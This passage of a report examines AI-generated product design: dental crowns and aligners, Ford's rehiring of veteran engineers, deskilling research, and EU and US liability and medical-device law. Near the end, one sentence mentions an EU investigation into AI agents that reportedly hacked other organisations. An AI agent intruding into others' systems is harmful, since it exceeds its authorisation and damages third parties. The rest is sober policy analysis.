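Editing one crown in five would bring the average design time to about 131 seconds, 65% less than designing without AI. But the crowns that need editing probably take longer to fix, and a person or a program has to identify them. If a technician spends a minute looking at every crown to decide, the average rises to 191 seconds and the time saving falls to 48%.

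Prices also limit how long a technician can spend on each design. DentalTwin's *Customer Guide* advertises single-crown designs for €3 and describes a process in which AI creates the design and a dental technician reviews and approves it. If the technician costs €40 an hour, €3 covers at most four and a half minutes of work, with nothing left for the software. An average edit in the implant study took almost that long, so a technician at such a service could correct only a minority of designs and would have to approve most of them quickly.

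The missing figure is the total time per crown, from design through inspection and correction to the dentist's grinding. A design that saves a technician four minutes may add five minutes of work for the dentist, whose time is more expensive. Vorovenci and colleagues recommend that future trials record both design time and adjustment time at the dentist's chair.

### Crowns in patients' mouths

Only one of the 14 studies in Vorovenci and colleagues' review tested crowns in patients. Win and colleagues compared AI and conventional designs in a nonrandomized study of 62 temporary crowns. The fit at the margin was similar on three sides and slightly worse for AI on the tongue side. The average bite error was larger for the AI crowns (149 µm versus 105 µm). The dentists fitted all the crowns after small adjustments and didn't have to remake any.

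The 2026 reviews disagree about this study. *A Systematic Review of the Accuracy of Crowns Designed Using Artificial Intelligence* lists it among the studies in which AI crowns had the more accurate bite. Vorovenci and colleagues give figures that suggest the opposite, though elsewhere they put the difference in the bite gap at only 3 to 4 µm. Their more detailed account, in which the AI crowns tended to make lighter contact, agrees with the lower contact counts in Cho, Yi and colleagues' experiment. The other review also provides weaker evidence about AI than its title suggests, because its only randomised trial compared conventional and digital ways of making temporary crowns, apparently without AI.

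The University of Hong Kong's randomised trial, *Clinical Evaluation of AI-Generated Dental Crowns*, lists 40 patients who need a crown on a back tooth. It compares crowns designed by a fully automatic system, which uses a surrogate model to find and correct concentrations of stress, with crowns that technicians design in ordinary software. Examiners will score the crowns on ten of the World Dental Federation's criteria, and the researchers will use repeated scans to measure wear. The trial is triple-blind, which usually means that patients, examiners and some of the other people involved don't know who got which crown. Its registry entry describes it as active and no longer recruiting, and gives no results.

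The trial should give better evidence than the bench tests on comfort, wear and early problems. It can't measure what human correction adds, because no group gets an AI crown that a technician has edited. Syfrah, a site that republishes trial records, lists another trial with two AI programs and a conventional group, but with only ten crowns in each.

Trials this small can't rule out rare harms. If 20 patients in Hong Kong receive AI crowns and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The trial also excludes people who grind their teeth severely, who are among the most likely to break a crown. If 5% of technicians' crowns and 7% of AI crowns failed within five years, a trial would need about 2,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Laboratories could detect such a difference sooner by recording how they designed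 each crown and tracking failures, but they would have to account for technicians getting the harder cases.

### Clear aligners

Clear aligners are removable plastic trays that straighten teeth. The patient wears a series of them, each shaped to move the teeth slightly. Usually, an orthodontist scans the teeth and sends the manufacturer a prescription. Software separates the scan into individual teeth and divides their movement into small stages, and a technician may adjust the result. The orthodontist then views the plan on a screen, asks for changes and approves it before the manufacturer makes the trays. Some orthodontists plan the movements themselves.

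The orthodontist approves the final position of the teeth, the order and speed of the movements, where to bond small attachments that help the trays grip, and whether to file enamel from between crowded teeth. Filing deserves particular attention because enamel doesn't grow back. A surface scan doesn't show the roots or the bone around them, so software can place a tooth where the bone won't safely support it, and the orthodontist may need X-rays to notice.

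A crown's shape is final once the dentist has fitted it, whereas an aligner plan is a forecast of how living tissue will respond over months. If the teeth fall behind the forecast, the orthodontist can scan them again and order a revised series of aligners, known as a refinement. This gives aligner treatment a chance for human correction that crowns lack. But the number of refinements is a poor measure of the quality of the software's plan. A patient may need one because the plan was unrealistic, because the teeth responded unusually or because the patient didn't wear the aligners enough. Some orthodontists also order a refinement to perfect a result that others would accept.

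The crown studies can't show how much an orthodontist's changes improve an aligner plan. A patient could try on an unedited crown and a corrected one in the same visit, but can follow only one aligner plan. If the orthodontist edits the software's plan and the teeth end up straight, nobody knows where the original plan would have put them. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign similar patients to edited or unedited plans, let an orthodontist stop any plan that looked unsafe, and track the patients' teeth, roots and gums for years after the last tray.

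## Can a company automate design and keep its expertise?

An orthodontist who spots an unsafe aligner plan draws on years of planning treatments and seeing how they turned out. Someone who has only approved plans made by software may not learn to spot the unsafe ones. A company that automates design could therefore find years later that it has too few people who can judge the results. Ford is the best-known company to report this kind of trouble, but many of the news stories went beyond what Ford said.

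### What Ford's executives said

In June 2026, Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements that we had" would produce a high-quality product. Bloomberg reported the remark in an article that SupplyChainBrain republished as *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, added that Ford had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted.

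Over three years, Ford brought in about 350 experienced specialists, whom it calls "gray beards". They lead design reviews, teach younger engineers and improve the AI tools. In a press release, Ford (2026) says it hired roughly 300 veteran engineers into vehicle engineering. It says these engineers have no daily production duties and hold mandatory weekly reviews to find possible failures before a design reaches the factory.

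One of the specialists, Samuel Matt, worked on a new option for the Explorer. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) reports that he and his team found during testing, before launch, that part of the manual tailgate closure didn't work. Nobody has reported whether the AI tools had examined the same part and missed the problem.

Poon's explanation is that experienced people left before passing on what they knew. TechSpot describes much of this knowledge as undocumented and built up over repeated product cycles. For example, a requirement might state the force a tailgate latch must withstand without mentioning that a similar latch once jammed after three winters of road salt. An engineer who had dealt with the jammed latches would know to ask about salt, but nothing in the written requirement would lead software to check for it.

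The public accounts don't explain what the AI did with the design requirements. Bloomberg quotes Poon as saying "ingesting", which suggests that the requirements were fed to a program. Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans*, which draws on The Verge's report of a briefing for journalists, has "adjusting", which suggests that the program changed them. Neither version establishes that Ford let software produce finished designs without people, so the case is weak evidence about end-to-end automated design.

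### What the headlines added

The title of Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* makes a much stronger claim, but the article doesn't identify any engineers Ford dismissed for that reason. A Detroit television station ran a similar headline, *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026). Poon was vague about why the earlier workers had left, according to *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026).

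Ford later told Motor1 that it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Rosenholtz quotes the statement in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. Bloomberg had reported that many were former employees. Both accounts can be true, but Ford hasn't published how many of the specialists were returning, new to the company or already working there.

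Ford may have lost some of its expertise before AI had much to do with it. Carscoops traces the shortage to a 2019 restructuring that cut 7,000 jobs under Jim Hackett, then the chief executive. On that account, Ford lost experienced people for ordinary cost reasons rather than because of AI, and then found that AI couldn't fill the gap, which is still a warning to other companies.

Reports also confused the work of quality engineers with that of inspectors. TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* reprints the Bloomberg text, which is about engineers, under a headline about inspectors. Ford does use AI for inspection. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that, according to Ford, more than 1,000 cameras across 33 plants check details such as hose and electrical connections and alert an operator when something looks wrong.

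Those cameras check whether workers have built the car as designed. If the design routes a hose too close to a hot exhaust, the cameras will pass every car whose hose follows that route. The veterans' design reviews are supposed to catch that sort of mistake. Ford is still using the cameras, and even if they failed, we would learn little about whether AI can design a car.

The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, goes further and attributes recalls to AI. But the same entry includes an assessment of a Business Insider article on Ford's AI quality tools, and that assessment found no indication that the tools had malfunctioned or caused harm.

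### Fewer early complaints, but a record for recalls

The best evidence of Ford's improvement comes from JD Power, a market research firm that surveys new owners after 90 days and adds repair records from dealers. JD Power (2026) ranked Ford first among mass-market brands, with 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than the year before. The industry average fell by 17 over the same period.

Ford's recall record looks much worse. Ford issued 153 recalls in 2025, more than any carmaker had issued before in one year, according to Motor1's *Ford Has Already Recalled 9.8 Million Cars This Year* (2026). The 2026 figures in the table come from *Ford Motor Company Recalls Reported in 2026* (2026), an independent listing of recalls filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. They run to 12 May, and Ford has issued more recalls since.

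| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per 100 new Fords | 193 | 152 |
| Problems per 100 new vehicles, whole industry | 192 | 175 |
| Ford recalls | 153 | 36 by 12 May |
| Vehicles in those recalls | Nearly 13 million | About 9.8 million by 12 May |

At the pace of those first 132 days, Ford would issue about 100 recalls in 2026, a third fewer than the year before. But the recalls have been larger, averaging about 270,000 vehicles each compared with about 85,000 in 2025, partly because one recall covered 4.4 million trucks.

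Neither measure is a good test of the veterans' work. JD Power counts minor problems as well as serious ones. Cupholders contributed more than anything else to the industry's improvement in 2026, because owners found them easier to reach and better at holding large bottles. The survey also covers only the first 90 days, so it would miss a brake part that cracks after four years.

Recalls measure safety more directly, but they usually concern older designs. FOX 9's *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts* (2025), for example, reports that Ford recalled some 2020 Escape and 2022 to 2024 Maverick hybrids in December 2025. Engineers who arrived in 2024 weren't responsible for the design of a 2020 car. Galhotra calls recalls a "lagging indicator" and expects them to fall, but he wouldn't say when.

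The number of recalls also depends on how a company handles them. AutoInformed reports that several recent Ford recalls redid repairs that had gone wrong. In November 2024, Ford agreed to a $165 million penalty to settle allegations that it had broken federal recall rules over faulty rearview cameras. Closer supervision since then may have made Ford quicker to recall cars, which would raise the count even if the designs hadn't got worse.

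Ford also changed a lot besides its design reviews. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality teams under one manager. It replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas and involved suppliers earlier, which it credits with a 30% drop in launch problems. Carscoops reports that Ford now tests vehicles for the equivalent of 15 years or 225,000 miles.

Automation may also have helped. Ford improved most in infotainment, which covers the touchscreen and phone connections. It had 12.2 fewer infotainment problems per 100 cars than the industry average, which made up about half of its total lead. Ford attributes its better software to hundreds of thousands of automated test scenarios, which it can rerun after a late change. If that is right, a large part of its first-place ranking came from more automated testing, in an area where a computer can run the product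 itself.

Ford's executives are credible when they say written requirements and AI weren't enough for them, because they had little to gain by admitting the mistake. Their evidence that the veterans caused the improvement is much weaker. According to The Autopian's *Why Ford Needed ‘Graybeards’ To Fix Problems AI Couldn’t Even See*, it will probably take another couple of years to find out whether they did.

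### Where reviewers come from

Experienced reviewers usually begin as junior designers. A junior engineer routes a hose, watches it melt in a test, finds out why and routes the next one differently. After several product cycles, the engineer can spot the hose that will melt in someone else's drawing. If software does the routing and fixes the failures before anyone sees them, the junior engineer gets finished designs to approve and misses most of this practice.

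The damage would take a long time to appear. Suppose a carmaker has 100 expert reviewers, each of whom spends ten years designing and then 20 years reviewing. If it hires $h$ junior designers a year, a share $p$ of them become reviewers, and each stays for $D$ years, the number of reviewers settles at

$$N = h\,p\,D$$

If a company hires 20 people a year, and a quarter of them become reviewers who stay in the role for an average of 20 years, it will have $20 \times 0.25 \times 20 = 100$ reviewers. If AI then takes over most of the junior work and the company hires only four people a year, the number of reviewers stays at 100 for ten years, because people hired earlier are still becoming reviewers. If one reviewer in 20 leaves each year, the number then falls to about 68 over the next decade and eventually to 20.

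The managers who cut the hiring would see only the savings. Once the shortage became obvious, training replacements would take another ten years. These figures are only an illustration, and better tools might reduce the number of reviewers the company needs.

Ford got around the delay partly by hiring from suppliers and other carmakers. That works for one company because others have trained the people it hires. If the whole industry automated junior design at once, companies would eventually have few veterans to recruit.

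A company can also lose expertise while keeping its staff. In an editor's note to The Autopian's article, a writer recalls that Chrysler wrote down too few of its best practices and encouraged engineers to change departments every two years. Few people stayed in one department long enough to see a type of part fail and learn how to prevent it. This can happen without AI, but a company that expects software to preserve all its knowledge may be less careful to prevent the loss.

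### Measured losses of skill

The clearest measurements come from medicine and programming. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it.

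The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the periods before and after, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. If the AI caused the drop, the result is worrying for design review, because these doctors had learned their skill long before and seem to have lost some of it within months.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers worked on tasks with an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is close to what a reviewer does. The experiment covered only one short session, so it can't show what happens over a ten-year career.

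People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write the code. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the first group may have been more interested in learning. Still, the result suggests that a company could keep AI but change how juniors use it.

### Can AI pass on what experts know?

AI might also spread expertise. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced a program that suggested replies, based partly on how the best agents handled customers. With the program, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced agents gained the most. When the program went down, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before it was introduced, so they had apparently learned from it.

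Ford is trying something similar by having its veterans improve the AI tools. Once an engineer has added the jammed latch to the program's records, the program can warn every new designer about road salt, even after the engineer retires. Rosenholtz concludes that the veterans are training their own replacements, though Ford hasn't said that their jobs are temporary.

Designers find out about their mistakes later than customer support agents do. A support agent often knows within minutes whether a reply solved the problem, and the company has thousands of similar conversations to learn from. A car designer may wait five years to find out that a seal leaks, and by then may be working on something else. Stored knowledge also covers mainly failures that have already happened. A new battery or material can fail in a way that no veteran has seen, and someone then has to work out the cause without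 a record of similar failures.

A dental laboratory could protect its technicians' skills with little extra work by having them design one crown in ten without AI. At the average times in the implant-crown study, each of those crowns would take 287 seconds longer than an AI design, which adds about 80 hours a year for a laboratory that makes 10,000 crowns annually. The laboratory could also monitor the software by comparing those crowns with the AI's designs for the same teeth. A carmaker can't design every tenth car by hand, but it could give junior engineers some brackets or hoses to design before they see the AI's version.

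### Following teams for long enough

Ford could use records it probably already has to group recalls by the year engineers approved the faulty design, and compare cars of the same age. If designs approved after the weekly reviews began had fewer serious faults in their first three years on the road than earlier designs did, that would be better evidence than the JD Power ranking. The comparison still couldn't separate the effect of the reviews from that of the 2023 reorganisation.

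To do that, a carmaker would need to compare similar teams over the same period. It could randomly assign teams that design comparable parts to one of three arrangements: AI tools with automatic checks, the same tools plus veteran reviewers, or the tools and reviewers plus regular design work by hand for junior staff. An outside group would record faults found before launch, then warranty claims and recalls, and judge how dangerous each fault was without knowing which team had designed the part. Any part that looked unsafe would count as a fault and go back for correction, whichever team had designed it.

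A trial that measured only recalls would have to be large. If 20% of parts under one arrangement led to a recall within five years, and 10% under another, the carmaker would need about 200 parts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Warranty claims are more common and would let the carmaker compare the arrangements sooner, though many are for faults that can't hurt anyone.

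The trial should also measure the engineers' skill. Once a year, engineers in every group would look for planted faults in a set of designs without using AI. If the junior engineers who mostly approved AI designs fell behind those who still did some designing, the company would find out years before its veterans retired.

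## Who answers for the design in law?

If a child is hurt because a helmet slipped, the family's lawyer has to show that the helmet was unsafe, whether a person or software designed it. In the EU and the United States, the law mostly requires companies to sell safe products and, in many industries, to document how they made them safe. Neither generally requires a person to create or approve a design, with medical devices the main exception.

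| Law | What it covers | Does a person have to take part in the design? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for injuries from defective products | No |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Consumer goods without a safety law of their own | No, but the manufacturer must analyse the risks |
| EU AI Act | AI systems, according to their use | Only if the design software itself counts as high-risk, which is unusual |
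| EU Medical Device Regulation | Custom-made devices, among others | A qualified professional must prescribe the device |
| US quality rule for medical devices | How companies design and make devices | People must review the design and sign certain approvals |
| US law on design defects | Lawsuits over unsafe designs | No |

### The EU's new liability directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's product liability rules from 1985. As a directive, it requires member states to pass laws of their own. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and earlier products stay under the old rules. The start date in the original text was off by one day, and the EU corrected it in May.

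Not every country was ready. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, counted three member states with finished laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with drafts and 12 with no published draft. Germany and Latvia have since adopted laws that start on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) and a notice from Latvia's parliament, the Saeima, *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*. Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland had still published no draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person may have to rely on the older law for a while, because a directive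 doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies.

The directive makes a manufacturer liable even if it took all reasonable care. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. "Manufacturer" includes anyone who has a product designed, so a helmet company can't escape liability by buying its design from an AI service. It also can't exclude liability by contract.

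Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how people will foreseeably use it and what its intended users need. The preamble adds that foreseeable use can include misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children, and that a warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe. A helmet that slips when a child leaves the strap loose could therefore be defective even if it passed every automatic check and the company's formalised requirement assumed a tight strap.

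The company has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so the defence fails if other engineers knew how to find a fault that the company's software missed. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence altogether.

The supplier of the design could be liable too. The directive treats a digital file that controls a machine as a product, and its preamble gives the example of a faulty design file for a 3D-printed object. A service that sells crown designs to laboratories might therefore have to pay for an injury caused by a faulty file. It is less clear when a company that only supplies the design program would be liable. Software is also a product under the directive, but a design program doesn't become part of the helmet, so the family would probably have to show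 that the program itself was defective and led to the injury.

### What a company may have to disclose

Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the preamble, that may mean creating new documents from existing records, so a company with logs of 100,000 simulations might have to produce a usable summary.

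The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. The company can try to rebut this presumption.

A further presumption helps claimants who face "excessive difficulties" because a case is technically complex. They need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the injury. The European Parliament and Council name machine learning as one source of such complexity. The presumption should therefore help someone injured by a product that contains AI, but it may help less if the product is an AI-designed foam helmet, because an expert can cut the helmet open and test it without understanding the software that designed it.

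Germany's law lets courts order third parties, including suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence. A family that sued only the helmet company could ask for records from the company's AI supplier. A third party that refuses can face penalties, but its refusal doesn't create a presumption against the manufacturer. A&O Shearman explains that a court can appoint an expert to examine secrets such as training data or development documents, and that at first only the other side's lawyers see the results.

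The EU had also planned a separate directive on liability for AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were still arguing over it in October 2026. Socialists and Greens want it back, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. However, the Act has a large gap in its coverage of design software.

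### Risk analysis and the AI Act

The General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024 to consumer goods, such as high chairs, that have no EU safety law of their own. Before selling such a product, the manufacturer must carry out an internal risk analysis and describe the features that matter for safety. Where appropriate, it must also record the possible risks and what it did about them. It must keep these documents for ten years.

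The Regulation doesn't specify who or what must do the analysis. A company could let a language model draft the list of hazards, but would still be responsible if the list was poor. Bicycle helmets come under the EU's rules on protective equipment instead. Those rules also require a risk assessment, and an outside body must examine each type of helmet, but they don't require a human designer either.

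Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight, but only of high-risk AI systems. Their makers must build them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article also mentions automation bias. An AI system can be high-risk because of its use, and the uses listed in the Act include recruitment and law enforcement, but not product design. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU safety laws.

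Most design software fits neither description. AI that sets the dose in an insulin pump is part of the pump and may need human oversight under the Act, but AI that only designed the pump's case is not part of the pump. Software that plans dental or orthodontic treatment is a possible exception, because it may itself be a medical device.

Even the oversight the Act does require has not started. Stanciuc reports that an amending package delayed a core part of the Act. The duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

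### Design review for US medical devices

US medical device law comes closest to requiring people in the design process. The *Quality Management System Regulation* (eCFR, 2024), which took effect on 2 February 2026, makes the international quality standard ISO 13485 binding on device manufacturers. The standard's design requirements apply to all devices in the two higher risk classes, II (which includes clear aligners) and III, and to a few in class I.

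Tartal, in *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides, takes an imaginary portable device through the process:

1. **Inputs.** The company turns "portable" into a weight. Its first version, 3 lb ± 1 kg, mixes units, so it changes the requirement to 3 lb ± 1 lb.
2. **Review.** A team compares the design with the requirements and realises that lifeguards and the Coast Guard will use the device at sea. They already carry other equipment, so the device now has to fit in a standard emergency bag.
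3. **Verification.** The team weighs and measures the device and checks that it fits in the packed bag.
4. **Validation.** Coast Guard staff carry production units in their bags and report that they barely notice the weight.

A program could easily have verified the original weight, but the review was useful because somebody noticed that the original requirement left out an important group of users. The FDA added design controls to its rules in the 1990s partly because a study found that such controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary recalls between 1983 and 1989.

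The previous rule required each design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review, but the new one doesn't. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) explains that reviews must include representatives of the functions concerned and other specialist staff, but the manufacturer may choose them. At a public meeting recorded in FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), an official confirmed that the standard doesn't explicitly require independent reviewers, but added that FDA expects people who can provide "meaningful oversight".

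Some documents also need a signature. Under the old rule, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a designated individual had to approve, sign and date the design requirements. FDA dropped a proposal to extend signatures to other records, but it interprets "approved" in ISO 13485 to mean signed and dated. The standard requires approval of the design inputs, outputs and later changes. FDA's separate rules on electronic signatures tie each signature to an individual, so a program can't sign for itself.

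A manufacturer could therefore let AI generate and verify every version of an aligner, but people would still have to take part in the reviews and give the approvals. Those approvals probably cover the aligner system and its design software rather than each patient's trays, because the company keeps one design file for each type or family of device.

According to RAPS's *Quality Management Systems for Drugs and Devices*, companies must also validate the software they use in design before its first use and after any change. A new AI model would count as a change.

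### The dentist's prescription

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a custom-made device must be for one particular patient. A professional authorised by national law, such as a dentist, must prescribe it in writing and give specific design characteristics "under that person's responsibility".

The definition doesn't require the dentist to draw the crown or approve the finished file. A dentist might specify the tooth, material and shade, send a scan, and leave the shape of the biting surface to the laboratory. The laboratory, as manufacturer, must keep records that explain the design. It also issues a statement that names the prescriber and declares that the crown meets the safety requirements, or lists any it doesn't fully meet. On this reading, software can design the crown within the prescription. The dentist is responsible for the prescription and for deciding whether the crown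 is fit to cement, and the laboratory is responsible for the crown it supplies. National rules on dental practice may add further duties.

Devices mass-produced by industrial methods don't count as custom-made, even if each one follows a prescription, so aligners from a large factory may not qualify. If they don't, the manufacturer is responsible for the design under the ordinary device rules, even though an orthodontist approves each treatment plan.

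### Proving a design defect in the United States

US product liability is mainly state law. A helmet has a *manufacturing defect* if it differs from its intended design, for example because its buckle is cracked. If every helmet has the same weak buckle because it was designed that way, a family that sues has to prove a *design defect*, and the court needs something to compare the design with.

In many states, a claim that a product's design was defective depends on whether there was a *reasonable alternative design*. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence courts, set out the test in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Texas also requires that the alternative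 was feasible when the product left the manufacturer's control and would not have made the product much less useful.

In a simplified form, the alternative is better if

$$B < (p_0 - p_1)\,L$$

where $B$ is the extra cost per product, including any loss of usefulness, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of injury with the actual and alternative designs, and $L$ is the cost of an injury. Suppose a buckle that children can tighten adds $2 to a helmet and cuts the chance of a serious head injury from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50,000. If such an injury costs $1 million, the buckle prevents an average of $30 of harm per helmet. Courts weigh these considerations without necessarily doing the sum.

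Other states ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California allows both approaches. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant there can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

None of these tests depends on whether a person or a program made the design. The company's conduct matters more if the family also claims negligence or asks for punitive damages. A company that released an AI design without competent review could be more vulnerable to those claims, but one that reviewed the design carefully could still be liable if the helmet was defective.

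### Rejected designs as evidence

Claimants usually hire an expert to propose an alternative design. A company that runs an automated search may already have hundreds of alternatives on file. The search log could therefore supply the alternative, but this is an inference from the test. We found no ruling or legal commentary on the question.

Suppose the software generated 1,000 helmet designs and rejected one with a better buckle because it was 8 g heavier. The log could show that the rejected design existed before the chosen helmet went on sale, what it would have cost, how it performed in simulation and why the software rejected it. Without the log, an expert would have to reconstruct all of this. The Restatement doesn't require a prototype if an expert can show that the company could have used the alternative in practice.

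The family would still have to show that the rejected helmet would have prevented or reduced the injury without creating serious new dangers. Simulated scores may be wrong, and hindsight makes a large log misleading. If each of the 1,000 rejected designs had a 1% chance of looking clearly better in one particular accident, about ten would look better by luck. A fair comparison has to cover all foreseeable accidents. The log might even help the company by showing that every helmet with the better buckle exposed more of the head.

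Knowledge of safer alternatives has hurt manufacturers in court. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) concerned a Ford Pinto that caught fire after being hit from behind. The jury heard that Ford had known of inexpensive ways to protect the fuel tank, and awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award. A jury could react similarly to a scoring formula that trades protection for savings of a few cents.

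A log showing that a safer design was rejected would probably matter less in the EU, where a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. A court could still consider the rejected design along with all the other circumstances.

Companies may be tempted not to keep such logs. FDA doesn't expect device makers to record every change proposed very early in design, so discarding early candidates wouldn't necessarily break its rule. But US courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, and a company without records will find it harder to defend its choice of design. It is less clear how EU courts will treat a company that never kept a log, because the duty to disclose covers evidence the company has.

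No court case or regulatory action over an AI-generated design for a consumer product has turned up. The EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that Stanciuc mentions is about AI agents that hacked other organisations. Some lawsuits may already involve AI-designed products without anyone noticing, since a claimant doesn't need to know what designed the product.

### Does a named approver help?

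Supporters of having a named person approve a design believe that people check more carefully when they have to sign, and that regulators need someone to question. Engineering licences work on this principle. In 1981, two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. A change to the design had doubled the load on a connection, and the engineers had approved the drawings without calculating whether the connection would hold. Missouri revoked two engineers' licences, and an appeals court upheld the decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects* (1988). Holding these engineers responsible was reasonable because they had the training and authority to check the connection.

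Approvers don't always have that much control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although an indicator light had misled them about a valve.

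Elish wrote about machine operators who are blamed for failures they had little control over. A technician who has only a few minutes to approve each AI-designed crown could end up in the same position, because the technician's name is on the approval even though the company chose the software and the price.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and shift responsibility away from the organisations that adopt the algorithms. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works before they rely on it. A dental laboratory that followed his advice would have to test whether its technicians catch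 faults that the automatic checks miss.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person may be included in an automated process to correct errors, slow it down or be accountable for it. They want laws to state which role the person has and to regulate the person and the machine as one system. An approver who catches few faults could still be useful as the person accountable for a release, as long as nobody counts their signature as a safety check.

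*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that to oversee a system effectively, a person needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. The technician may be free to reject a crown but have no way of knowing where the software tends to go wrong.

Under the EU's liability directive, an injured person can claim from the manufacturer without finding out who approved the design, and an employee's signature doesn't transfer the company's liability to the employee. Compensation therefore doesn't depend on having a named approver. The signature has more effect on dismissals, professional licences and possible criminal charges, where an approver without real control is most likely to be treated unfairly.

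The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance, who must ensure that devices are properly checked before release. It also forbids the company to put that person at a disadvantage for doing the job properly. A dental laboratory could go further and give its approver the power to halt all releases.
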